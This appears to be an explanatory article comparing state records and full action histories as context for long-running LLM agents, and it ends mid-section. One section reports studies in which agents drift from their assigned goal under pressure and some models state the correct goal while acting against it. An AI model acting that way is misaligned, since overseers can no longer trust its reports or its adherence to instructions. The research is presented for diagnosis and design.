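# Current state or action history: what to show a long-running AI agent

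## What the model sees at each step of a long task

An AI agent is a language model set up to carry out a task through a series of actions, such as editing files, searching the web or changing database entries. The model only turns text into more text. It cannot open a file, and it keeps nothing from one call to the next. Ordinary software, called the scaffold (or "harness"), assembles the model's input, carries out the action the model outputs, and stores whatever the next call will need.

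A long task may take several hundred model calls, and for each one the scaffold has to give the model some account of what came before. It can send the history, an ordered record of past actions, their results and, if the scaffold keeps it, the model's reasoning. It can also send a state record, an explicit account of how things stand now, either instead of the history or alongside it. The choice affects how often the agent makes mistakes, how much a run costs, and how well anyone can check the work afterwards.

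### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in which Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs. The scaffold combines standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request into a prompt, the text sent to the model. The model returns either a message for the user, which ends the loop, or a request for an action, such as running a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests an action, the scaffold runs it, adds the output (which researchers call an observation) to the end of the prompt and calls the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds.

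The company that hosts the model normally stores none of this between calls. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the interface is stateless, so developers must send the full conversation every time. Anthropic has a test feature that keeps a conversation on its servers until five minutes after the last request. OpenAI has a comparable option, but Codex doesn't use it, partly to suit customers who do not allow OpenAI to retain their data. These features reduce network traffic, but the model still has to work from the whole conversation.

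The context window is the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model can use in one call. Bolin points out that this limit covers the model's output as well as its input. A scaffold that appends everything will eventually reach the limit, and the next request will fail.

### One item in a warehouse

*SKILL.state* (Badhe, Tiwari and Chung, 2026) tested agents in a simulated warehouse with 500 shelves, each of which holds one item or nothing. The agent receives a text alert when a shipment arrives, a customer orders something or a shelf needs maintenance, and it replies with one of four commands (Store, Move, Ship or Wait). If the command is impossible, such as when the chosen shelf is already full, the simulation returns an error and changes nothing.

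Suppose item_12 arrives and the agent stores it on shelf 42. Shelf 42 then needs maintenance, so the agent moves the item to shelf 7. When a customer later orders it, the correct command is to ship item_12 from shelf 7. An agent that tries to ship it from shelf 42 has lost track of where the item is.

In a history-only design, the prompt for that last step looks roughly like this:

```
Instructions: You run a warehouse with 500 shelves.
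Commands: Store, Move, Ship, Wait.

History:
Step 1. Shipment arrived containing item_12.      -> Store item_12 shelf_42
Step 2. Stored. Maintenance required on shelf_42. -> Move item_12 shelf_42 shelf_7
Step 3. Moved.                                    -> Wait

Latest observation: Customer ordered item_12.
Give the next command.
```

A state-only design replaces the three steps with one line:

```
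Instructions: (the same)

State record: {"shelf_7": "item_12"}

Latest observation: Customer ordered item_12.
Give the next command and any change to the state record.
```

A combined design includes both:

```
Instructions: (the same)

State record: {"shelf_7": "item_12"}

History: (steps 1 to 3, as above)

Latest observation: Customer ordered item_12.
Give the next command and any change to the state record.
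```

These are simplified versions of the templates that Badhe and colleagues used to compare the designs. The instructions were the same in each, so only the context differed. The difference would matter more in a real run than with the three past steps shown here, because dozens of events about other items would separate step 1 from step 2, and the history-only prompt would also include the model's reasoning at every step. To answer the order from the history, the model has to find each mention of item_12 and use the latest one, while with the state record it has to look up one entry. The combined prompt allows either method, but the record and the history can disagree, and the template has no rule for which to follow.

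In the state-only reply, the model returns the command to ship and a change to the record, which here deletes the entry for shelf 7. The scaffold checks that the change is valid, merges it into the record and drops the model's reasoning from all later prompts. In Badhe and colleagues' design, the scaffold merges the change before the command runs, so if the warehouse rejects the command, the record is wrong until the model corrects it on a later step.

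### From the history to the state

The relation between a history and a state record can be written as a rule. Let oₜ be the observation at step t and aₜ the action the agent then takes. The history at step t is

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

and the state record sₜ comes from the previous record, the last action and the new observation:

sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), starting from an empty record s₀.

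*Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (Chittepu, Addanki et al., 2026) uses a rule of this form and explains why it has to work one step at a time. A function that computed the record directly from cₜ would need the entire history at every step, so the scaffold would have to keep the history that the record was meant to replace.

For the warehouse, f can be very simple. When an observation confirms a Store or a Move, enter the item under its new shelf and clear the old one; when it confirms a Ship, clear the shelf; otherwise leave the record alone. Applied to item_12, that gives:

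| Step | Observation | State record after it | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shipment arrived containing item_12 | empty | Store item_12 shelf_42 |
| 2 | Stored; maintenance required on shelf_42 | shelf_42: item_12 | Move item_12 shelf_42 shelf_7 |
| 3 | Moved | shelf_7: item_12 | Wait |
| 4 | Customer ordered item_12 | shelf_7: item_12 | Ship item_12 shelf_7 |

The record in the third column follows from the history and the rule, but the history can't be recovered from the record. If the agent had put item_12 straight onto shelf 7 when it arrived, the record at step 4 would be the same, so it doesn't show that the item was ever on shelf 42.

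An agent's current state is like a bank balance, and its action history is like the list of transactions. The full list determines the balance, but different lists can produce the same balance. A balance of $100 could come from a single deposit of $100, or from a deposit of $500 and a withdrawal of $400. The balance is enough to decide whether a payment of $80 can go through, but it doesn't show who withdrew the $400. Banks keep the transactions as well for this reason, and an agent that works from a state record alone can similarly lack information it needs.

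The history determines the record only if f is deterministic. Chittepu and colleagues restrict theirs to deterministic programs because a random error at one step could carry over into every later record after the history is discarded. If a language model writes the updates instead, the same history can produce different records on different runs. Both the history and the record also contain only what reached the agent. If a worker moves item_12 to another shelf and no alert goes out, the two will agree but both will be wrong about where the item is.

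### Where the designs came from

The appended transcript became the default with the prompting method in *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). *ReAct* defined the agent's context as all past observations and actions, as in cₜ above, and added a new kind of action, the "thought". A thought is written reasoning that joins the context for later steps but changes nothing in the outside world. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the method beat agents trained on thousands of examples by 34 percentage points after seeing only one or two worked examples.

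Some of those first tasks were very short, though. Yao and colleagues capped their two question-answering tasks at seven and five steps because more steps did not help, and a seven-step transcript takes up little room. Even so, one frequent failure was that the model got stuck in a loop, repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. Later scaffolds added planners, skill libraries and reviews of failed attempts, but Chittepu and colleagues observe that they still passed the growing context to the model as before.

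*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier system that worked differently. It was a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to answer questions by browsing the web, with up to 100 browsing actions per question. Each step started with a fresh context that held the question, the text of the current page and a summary, which was the model's only link to previous steps. This is close to a state-only design, except that the summary included past actions.

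Explicit state records are older still. Telephone and voice assistants of the early 2010s used dialogue state tracking, in which one component estimated what the caller wanted and kept it in named slots, such as area, price range and type of food. *The Dialog State Tracking Challenge Series* (Williams, Henderson and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which a caller asks for a cheap place in the north of town, so the area slot is set to north and the price range to cheap. The system suggests a café. The caller then asks for something similar, maybe in the south, and the tracker should overwrite the area and keep the price. Overwriting the area is the same operation as changing shelf 42 to shelf 7.

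Getting the slots right was hard enough to support a series of public competitions, the first of which presented its results in 2013. In the second, callers changed their minds in about 40 percent of dialogues. The best trackers reached roughly 78 percent accuracy, compared with 72 percent for the baseline, and speech recognition errors limited the maximum possible accuracy to 85 percent. These trackers worked from all of the dialogue so far. Badhe and colleagues give this as the main difference from their own scaffold, which discards the transcript and acts on the record alone.

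### Living with a growing prompt

A scaffold that resends the whole history at each step repeats a lot of text. If every step adds the same amount, a run of T steps sends T(T+1)/2 steps' worth of text in total. A 100-step run therefore sends 5,050 steps' worth, of which only 100 are new. Developers who keep the history mainly use prompt caching and compaction to handle this repetition.

With prompt caching, when a new request begins with the same text as a recent one, the provider reuses its earlier computation for that text and charges less for it. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists the reduced price as 2.5 to 10 percent of the ordinary input price, depending on the model. The match must be exact from the first token, so if one word near the top changes, the provider must process everything after it again. Cached text also expires, by default after five minutes without use. An agent that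 waits half an hour for a delivery therefore returns to an empty cache unless its developer has paid for the one-hour version.

An append-only history suits this arrangement well because each prompt begins with the whole of the previous one. Bolin reports that the Codex team takes care to preserve that property. When the working directory changes mid-run, the scaffold appends a new message instead of correcting the earlier one that named the old directory. The prompt then contains both directories, and the model has to go by the later mention, as it does with shelf 42 and shelf 7.

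A state record changes often, so its position affects how much of the prompt can be cached. In the combined prompt above, which follows the order that Badhe and colleagues used, the record comes before the history. Whenever an item moves, the record changes and the cached copy of the history after it can't be reused. A developer can avoid this by placing the record after the history and setting the provider's cache to stop at the end of the history. In a state-only prompt, only the instructions repeat reliably, but there is far less text to pay for.

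Caching makes a long history cheaper but doesn't help it fit in the context window. To make it fit, scaffolds use compaction, which replaces older history with a shorter version, usually a summary written by a model. Codex compacts automatically once the conversation passes a set number of tokens. Pi, another coding agent, keeps about the last 20,000 tokens unchanged and summarizes what came before, as its developer explains in Earendil's *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026). In the warehouse example, steps 1 to 3 might shrink to "item_12 arrived and is now on shelf 7". That sentence is partly history and partly state, and how much of each survives depends on what the summarizing model writes. The first request after a compaction also can't reuse the cache from the summary onwards, because the recent messages now follow different text.

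### What the scaffold stores

A scaffold can remove steps 1 to 3 from the prompt and still keep their original text on disk. The log is the complete record of a run that the scaffold keeps, whether or not the model sees it again.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service built on this separation. The service records every event in a run in an append-only log. The scaffold fetches any range of events from the log, reworks them if necessary, and passes the result to the model. If the scaffold crashes, a new one reads the log and continues from the last event. Anthropic's reason for the separation is that it is difficult to know in advance which tokens later steps will need, and messages removed by compaction can be recovered only if they have been stored.

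The terms history-only, state-only and combined describe the prompt, and what to log is a separate decision. A state-only warehouse agent can have a complete log, so that the model sees one line about item_12 while an inspector who wants to know why the item left shelf 42 can look up the maintenance alert in step 2. A history-only agent can have a less complete record if its scaffold overwrites the transcript with a summary at each compaction and saves no copy. The reasoning that Badhe and colleagues drop from the prompt after every step could also be logged with almost no overhead, but the scaffold has to log it at the time because the model will not have it later.

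## Recognizing when an agent has lost track

An agent makes a state-tracking error when it acts on a false belief about the current state despite having received the information that would have prevented the mistake. For example, a warehouse agent makes this error if it receives confirmation that item_12 was moved from shelf 42 to shelf 7, then tries to ship it from shelf 42. If nobody had reported the move to the agent, this would not be a state-tracking error, because the agent would have had no way to know.

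Context drift is a change in an agent's behaviour or goals caused by its accumulated context rather than by the task. A drifting agent may still have an accurate record of the current state, such as the shelf each item is on. But it might repeat a malformed command because its history is full of malformed commands, or start to put the wishes in recent customer messages ahead of its original instructions.

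A developer can correct an agent's false belief by putting the right fact in the prompt, but that does little for an agent that already has the facts and is following a bad pattern in its own history.

### What shows up in a log

State-tracking errors are often visible in single steps, such as when the agent uses an outdated value or repeats finished work. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, describes coding agents that, as conversations grew longer, increasingly reread files they had already processed, repeated tool calls that had failed and wrote redundant summaries. This extra text takes up room in the context. But an agent should reread a file that someone has edited and rerun a test after a fix, so a repeat is suspicious mainly when nothing has changed since the last time.

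Goal drift is harder to see. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that it emerges gradually from actions that each look plausible, so someone who reviews one step at a time may approve all of them. Drift is easier to spot in comparisons across the whole run, such as recent actions against the original instructions, or the error rate in the last hundred steps against the first hundred.

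Some symptoms fit both faults. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, earlier models sometimes treated a message meant to steer a task as a new goal and lost track of the original request or earlier constraints. That could be drift towards the latest message or a false belief about which instructions still apply. OpenAI says the new model does better but gives no measurement of this problem.

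### How a model works out the current state

In a history-only design, the model has to derive the current state from a list of events. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies how models do this by inspecting their internal activations on short texts about seven boxes. Each text lists what the boxes contain, gives instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" or "Remove the jar from Box 2", and ends with the unfinished sentence "Box 1 contains the".

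A person might keep a list of what is in each box and update it after each instruction. If a model did the same, its activations should contain the whole list by the end of the text. Tang and colleagues tested this with probes, simple classifiers trained to read one fact from the activations. In CodeLlama-13B, probes for the location of every object were right less than 30 percent of the time for objects the text had mentioned, compared with about 12 percent for guessing. Probes for whether an object was in the box named in the last sentence were right almost 90 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The model evidently gathers the relevant facts when the question arrives rather than maintaining a running state. It also appears to combine all the changes in parallel instead of applying them in order.

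Removals expose the weakness of this method. Tang and colleagues found that the model marks the removed object's name with a kind of tag, which makes the object a less likely answer for every box, including boxes that the instruction didn't mention. In the original test set each object existed only once, so this shortcut gave correct answers and nobody had reason to suspect it. They then wrote 300 examples of each of three situations in which the shortcut should fail. These are the shares of cases in which the model wrongly left out the object:

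| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes an object from a box that never held it | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes hold the same kind of object, and the text removes one | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes an object and later puts it in a box again | 62% | 1% |

Cancelling the tag in a single layer of the network brought the object back in 59 to 74 percent of the failures in the first two rows, which is good evidence that the tag causes those failures. It worked less often in the third row (24 and 50 percent), where the model also has to get the order of events right.

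All three situations occur in a warehouse. Two shelves may hold the same product, and stock that leaves may return. A rejected command resembles the first row because the text "Ship item_12 shelf_42" stays in the history even though nothing left the shelf.

But the models in these tests are old, and they answered without writing out any reasoning. Reasoning helps because the model can write down each intermediate state and read it back. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) measured the difference on a task in which three people in a line swap places up to ten times. The model then says whether one person is to the left or right of another. GPT-3.5 fell from 95 percent with no swaps to 54 percent after one and 48 percent after two, which is no better than chance. Llama 3 70B scored 52 percent after ten swaps when it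 answered directly and 84 percent when it reasoned step by step. GPT-4o made almost no mistakes either way. The older finding that language models lose track after a couple of updates no longer holds in general, at least for worlds this small.

The newest models go further and invent their own notation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model wrote the rules of unfamiliar games as logical statements and developed a shorthand for them. Its score still depended on what the scaffold preserved between requests. The model scored 62.7 percent when the scaffold carried forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9 percent when the scaffold also preserved its reasoning and compacted long conversations.

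### Correct updates from a wrong starting point

A model's account of the state can be wrong even when the model updated it correctly. *Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) studies a language model trained to simulate Python programs. For each step of a program, the model writes the next command and then the value of every variable. In the test for long runs, a program shuffles the values of five variables 8 to 128 times, and the model has to give the final values.

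Accuracy collapsed beyond 64 shuffles. Most failures began when the model wrote a command that was not in the program, although the collapse looks like a failure to keep track. Every value after the wrong command was bound to be wrong, however carefully the model worked it out. When Rahmani supplied the correct command at every step and tested only the updates, the model got 90 percent of the 128-step runs right. When reading a log, it helps to check whether each recorded state follows from the action before it. If it does, the error lies in an earlier action, and a better update rule would not have helped.

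Text was an exception. When programs applied several text-editing functions in a row, accuracy fell from 75 percent with two functions to 25 percent with five, while accuracy on programs of similar structure that worked on numbers, lists and other data was 100 percent with five. Rahmani attributes this to the way text is split into tokens. The same characters can become different tokens depending on their neighbours, so the model may not find text that is there. An agent that has to change serial numbers or file paths would do better to run a small program that makes the change.

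*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) measured several kinds of tracking separately within one task. Qwen3-8B, a small model running without reasoning, processed 400 ledger records one at a time. For each record it had to write a running count, add two numbers and flag any code that had appeared before. Over 20 runs, the count was never wrong in 8,000 steps, and the error rate for the additions stayed below half a percent. But the risk of a first error in recognizing repeated codes rose from 0.19 percent per step in the first half of a run to 1.1 percent in the second.

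These late errors were of two kinds. The model missed 28 of 160 repeats of codes that had first appeared 150 or 300 steps earlier. It also began to flag new codes as old, once among the 3,860 new codes before step 200 and 39 times among the 3,740 after it. An agent that misses a repeat does finished work again, while one that raises a false alarm skips work it has never done. Skipped work is easier to overlook because it leaves no entry in the log.

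Extra text also disrupted the count, even when the text was useful. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs, with little effect on the additions. A list of the codes already seen reduced the errors on repeats, but it also made the count wrong in every run.

In a further test, Serval changed one of the model's past answers to make the count 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and was still exactly 10 too high about 20 steps later. With a reminder of the correct count before each new record, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps. A constant gap like this means that the agent made one error and has updated correctly since, so one correction may be enough. The experiment doesn't establish this, though, because Serval repeated the reminder at every step.

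### How small errors add up

A simple formula shows why even rare errors matter in long runs. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before, and one wrong step ruins the task. The probability of getting two steps right is p × p, and the probability of getting t steps right is pᵗ. To find the horizon H at which the chance of success has fallen to s, set pᴴ equal to s and take logarithms of both sides:

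H × ln(p) = ln(s), so H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For even odds, s is 0.5 and ln(s) is about −0.693. At 99 percent accuracy per step, ln(p) is about −0.01005, so H is about 69 steps. At 99.9 percent, H is about 693 steps, so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the horizon about ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula to argue that tests of short tasks understate progress, since a gain of 0.9 percentage points looks negligible on such a test. But most businesses would want better than even odds. For a 90 percent chance of success, the horizons at the same two accuracies are only about 10 and 105 steps.

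Both assumptions can fail. The first is that accuracy is constant and errors are independent. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models on four artificial tasks of different lengths. A curve of the form pᵗ, which this assumption predicts, fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, success stayed near perfect up to some length and then dropped. Within long runs, however, average accuracy per step fell from 58 percent in the first third to 44 percent in the last third. A horizon calculated from early steps would be too long for agents like these.

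One of Mittal's tasks required the agent to follow a hidden chain by calling a tool at each link. Seven of the nine models succeeded in every trial with two links, but with sixteen links the best model succeeded in only a third of trials. The models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, are far less capable than current ones, and the published rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from about 15 trials. The exact rates matter less than the fact that a test with two links would not have revealed the failures on longer chains.

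Putting an average into the formula is also risky. Mittal gives a mean accuracy per step of 0.61 and projects a success rate of 42 percent for eight-step tasks, but 0.61 to the power of eight is about 2 percent. The higher figure makes sense only as an average over very different cases, including some where the model hardly ever fails and others where it hardly ever succeeds. A developer using the formula should measure p on the task the agent will do.

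The second assumption is that the agent never recovers. In the warehouse, a command to ship from an empty shelf returns an error, so the agent can look again and lose only a step. If it ships the wrong item, the simulation has no way to get it back. The formula is therefore too pessimistic for errors that are easy to notice and undo, and more accurate for silent or permanent ones. In Mittal's long runs, though, the first error typically came about a third of the way through, and the models rarely recovered. *Beyond the Leaderboard* describes this as a "no-recovery bottleneck", in which most current agents have little ability to detect a wrong intermediate state and return to a good one.

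Stronger models can handle longer tasks before losing track, but they still lose track eventually. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code for 3D scenes in which one event has to trigger the next. On one set of tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 (run in the Claude Code scaffold) and GPT-6 Astra both fell to roughly a fifth of their short-task scores when the chain reached 13 stages. GPT-6 Astra held up best when it ran in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, so the decline doesn't depend on the model alone.

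### Mistakes that make further mistakes likelier

Accuracy might fall during a run because the prompt gets longer, or because it fills up with the model's own errors. Sinha and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these explanations. They gave the model a dictionary that assigned numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. Each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The dictionary and the words gave the model all the knowledge and the plan it needed, so only execution could go wrong.

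Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even for the best model in this part of the study, Qwen3-32B answering without reasoning, the chance of an error-free run dropped below 50 percent within 15 turns. By the formula above, a constant accuracy of at most about 95.5 percent per turn would give the same result, but the measured accuracy fell as the turns went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history had no errors, any loss of accuracy since the first turn had to come from length. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect under this condition. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell, including in those large models. A model's tendency to make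 new errors when its history contains its own past errors is called self-conditioning.

This differs from Serval's model, which kept counting correctly from a wrong number. Sinha and colleagues marked a turn as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even when that total was already wrong, so the decline came from new errors. They suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same ability that lets a model learn from examples in its prompt. Language models learn to produce likely continuations, and a history full of errors makes another error more likely.

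Letting the model reason before it answers largely solved the problem in this test. Qwen3 models trained to do so kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. The training may have made them aim for a correct result rather than a likely continuation. The scaffold also removed their earlier reasoning from the prompt, and the new reasoning did not refer back to previous answers. Removing earlier history also helped models without this training, but prompting them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

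Most current agents run on reasoning models, so the steep decline in the original experiment is no longer a good guide to them. It remains relevant to setups that turn reasoning off to save time or money. Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic agent tests, including the household game ALFWorld and a simulated web shop.

### Sliding away from the assigned goal

An agent's history can influence its goal as well as its accuracy. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They instructed the agent to pursue one goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. They then used emails and news articles to pressure it toward another goal, such as higher profits, but never ordered it to switch.

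The drift score measures how far each run departed from one that had no such pressure. If the agent put 80 percent of its budget into stocks that suited its goal in the quiet run and 60 percent under pressure, the score was 0.2. When the assigned goal was profit and was stated plainly, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. An instruction to pursue only that goal and ignore emissions removed most of the drift.

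Stronger wording was not enough to prevent drift when the agent had to switch goals. In another version, the instructions told it to pursue profit first and return to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size. The longer the first phase lasted, the more the agents drifted afterwards. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 steps of pursuing profit, though it sometimes failed to sell the ones it already held. Across models, drift through inaction was larger than drift through action, and inaction is hard to spot in a log of actions.

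Length alone did not explain the drift. Most of it disappeared when Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with filler of the same length. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with random text, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests the models were copying the pattern of their past behaviour. Arike and colleagues treat this evidence as only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

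In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the 30-step pressure test with newer models, and every model except GPT-4o mini showed practically no drift. The earlier finding that all models drift under pressure in this test is therefore out of date.

Each model then took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually identified the right goal but had trouble carrying it out, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. When the takeover followed a 32-step phase with a different goal, only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently. The others typically invested new money correctly but left the old holdings in place. Reasoning thus protects less well against an inherited goal than against inherited arithmetic errors. A developer who gives a stronger model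 the whole history of a failing run can't count on it to correct the course.

In the earlier study, the goals that models stated at the end of a run closely matched their measured drift. Menon and colleagues, however, found that several models stated the right goal while acting against it. Asking an agent what its goal is may have worked as a check in 2025, but it is not enough for newer models.

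Changing an agent's instructions mid-run can also fail. Menon and colleagues edited the goal at the top of the prompt after 15 steps and left the history unchanged. Without reasoning, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal, but Sonnet switched to the new one when it used reasoning. Appending a message, as Codex does when its working directory changes, at least puts the new information after the old.

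Other results limit how far one can generalize. In a simulated emergency room, where the task was to rank insured patients first and the pressure was to rank the sickest first, most models recovered fully after taking over from GPT-4o mini, though there were only five runs per setting. In the trading test, GPT-5-mini's apparent drift vanished once the instructions made clear that the budget included stocks it already held, so the effects of vague wording can be mistaken for drift. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that three coding models broke their instructions more often over time when the pressure appealed to a safety value such as privacy or security. Pressure increased drift in all the models, but the number of steps had a much less consistent effect. A drift score measures only the distance from the assigned goal, so a high score can reflect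 behavior that many people would prefer, such as ranking the sickest patients first in the emergency room.

### Long prompts on newer models

*CORVUS* (2026) summarizes several earlier experiments suggesting that models get worse as their prompts grow. Models often underused information in the middle of a long prompt, and they sometimes worked well only up to a length much shorter than their advertised context window. In one study, extra length hurt performance even when the model had found all the relevant information. Some developers now call this effect "context rot."

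The newest models have nearly overcome the difficulty of finding things in a long prompt. OpenAI's MRCR test hides several almost identical items in a long conversation and asks for a particular one. In the version with eight such items, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent in prompts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3 percent in prompts of up to a million. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5 and 73.8 percent. Picking out the latest of many mentions of item_12 is a similar problem, so a current model may do it reliably where a model from a year ago would have failed.

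Following connections through a long prompt is even harder. The GraphWalks test fills the prompt with a list of links between points and asks the model which points can be reached from a given start. Agentpedia quotes results from Anthropic's (2026) June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 with 256,000 tokens and 79.4 with a million, while the older Opus 4.8 fell from 85.9 to 68.1. Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens when it only had to find the points that link directly to a given one. An agent that must trace an item through a series of moves has a task closer to the harder one, following a chain of links.

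Shortening the prompt is not a safe fix either. Mittal compared runs that kept the full history with runs that kept only recent messages and a carried-over state. As the number of steps grew, success fell faster in the runs with shortened histories. No run had more than 32 steps, so the full histories were probably short enough to do little harm, and cutting them mostly removed information the model needed.

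### Telling the causes apart

Developers can also use the experiments above to diagnose a failure. If the log contains the exact prompt for the step that went wrong, a developer can change one thing in it and run the step again, preferably several times, because the same prompt can produce different answers. It helps to confirm first that the agent had received the fact in question, since otherwise none of these causes applies.

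| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses an outdated fact | State-tracking error | State the current fact just before the request. If the action is now right, tracking was at fault. |
| It repeats finished work, or skips work it never did | Failure to match the current step with past ones | Compare the task list with the results in the log, then rerun the step with a list of what is done. |
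| A value is wrong by a constant amount | One early error, carried forward | Recalculate the value from the log and correct it once. The gap should not return. |
| The recorded state is wrong but follows from the recorded actions | A wrong action | Supply the right action and see whether the next update is correct. |
| New errors become more frequent and resemble old ones | Self-conditioning | Correct the old errors in the history and keep its length the same. Accuracy should recover. |
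| Actions, or missing actions, serve a different goal | Goal drift or unclear instructions | Make the instructions explicit. If that changes nothing, rerun with the instructions and current state but no history. |
| Errors increase although the history is correct | Long prompt | Remove text that the step does not need and keep every relevant fact. |

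## Deciding whether a state record can replace the history

A state record can replace the history if it holds everything from the past that affects what the agent should do from now on. Such a record is called a sufficient state, and the agent does as well with it as it would with the full history. Designing one is difficult because the designer has to choose what to record before knowing what the agent will face.

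### Two histories, one record

One way to apply the test is to look for two different histories that leave the same record, as when item_12 reaches shelf 7 directly in one run and by way of shelf 42 in another. If the agent will only have to handle shipments, orders and maintenance alerts, the right commands are the same in both runs, so the record is enough. But if someone can ask for the item to go back to its first shelf, the right commands differ and the agent needs more than the record.

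Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Dude, Where's My State?*, turn this comparison into a definition. Let F(x, u) be the output that the task requires after history x if the future inputs are u. Two histories x and x′ can share a record only if

F(x, u) = F(x′, u) for every future u that the task allows.

If all possible histories are sorted into N groups that can each share a record, the record needs at least log₂ N bits to tell the groups apart. In one example, an agent can investigate a time-zone bug in six different ways, and then only has to say which file to edit and whether the returned date should carry a time zone. The six histories lead to four different answers, so two bits are enough, however long the investigations were.

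How much a record must contain therefore depends on what the agent may have to do next. An agent that has read sixteen numbers and must report the largest needs to keep only that number, but it needs all sixteen if someone may ask for any of them by label. When Mehrotra and colleagues tested models on the second task, the models answered 99.7 percent of questions correctly with all sixteen values available and 9.2 percent with only the latest two. They still answered almost all questions correctly about the values they could see.

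Another experiment confirmed that missing information caused such errors. In a task that alternated between storing values and recalling them, four models were right on 11.3 percent of the steps for which the needed value was missing. Accuracy rose to 100 percent when the researchers put the value back, and fell to zero when they inserted an irrelevant value of the same length. A developer can make the same comparison when a state-only run fails, by retrying the failed step once with the fact that seems to be missing and once with filler of the same length. If only the fact fixes the step, the state record left out information the agent needed.

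Even when a small sufficient record exists, a model may not write it. In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's compaction service a list of 15,000 items and told it that later questions would only ask whether a given item was on the list. After compaction, the answers were close to random guesses. A Bloom filter of the same size, a standard data structure that answers such questions with occasional false alarms, had a much lower error rate.

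### Belief states

The history often leaves the current state uncertain, because a command may time out without confirmation or a sensor may be wrong. The standard model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent can't see the state of the world directly. Each action changes that state with known probabilities, and each observation gives partial information about it.

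Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, say that an agent in this setting should remember a belief state, which assigns a probability to every possible state of the world. They illustrate it with a corridor of four squares, where the third is the goal and the other three look identical. The agent knows only that it is equally likely to be on any of those three. It tries to move east, which works 90 percent of the time and otherwise takes it west. If a wall is in the way, it stays where it is.

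| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 (goal) | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| After one move east, goal not seen | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |
| After a second move east, goal not seen | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0 | 0.736 |

The second row gives the probability that the agent is on each square after its move. It is on square 2 if it started on square 1 and moved as intended, which has probability 0.333 × 0.9 = 0.3. It is on square 4 if it started there and ran into the wall, which also has probability 0.3. It is on square 1 if a move from square 1 or 2 went wrong, which has a total probability of 0.067. The remaining 0.333 is the probability that it reached the goal. The agent would have noticed reaching the goal, so the row excludes that possibility and divides the other three figures by 0.667 to make them add up to one.

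In general, after action a and observation o, the new probability of state s′ is

b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ P(o | a, b)

where b(s) is the old probability of state s. The update needs only the old belief, the action and the observation, so the agent can discard the history as it goes. The classical result is that it loses nothing by doing so. Given a correctly computed belief state, no further detail about past actions or observations would raise the reward the agent can expect.

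The result does not hold for a record of only the single most likely state. After the first move east, squares 2 and 4 are equally likely, and the goal lies east of one and west of the other. A record with either square alone will be wrong more often than right. Kaelbling and colleagues add that an unsure agent may do best to gather information first, for instance by reading a sign. Suppose a Move command in the warehouse times out, so item_12 may be on shelf 7 or still on shelf 42. If the record contains "shelf_7: item_12", the entry looks as certain as any other, and the agent has no reason to check the shelf before shipping.

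### Why a written record has no such guarantee

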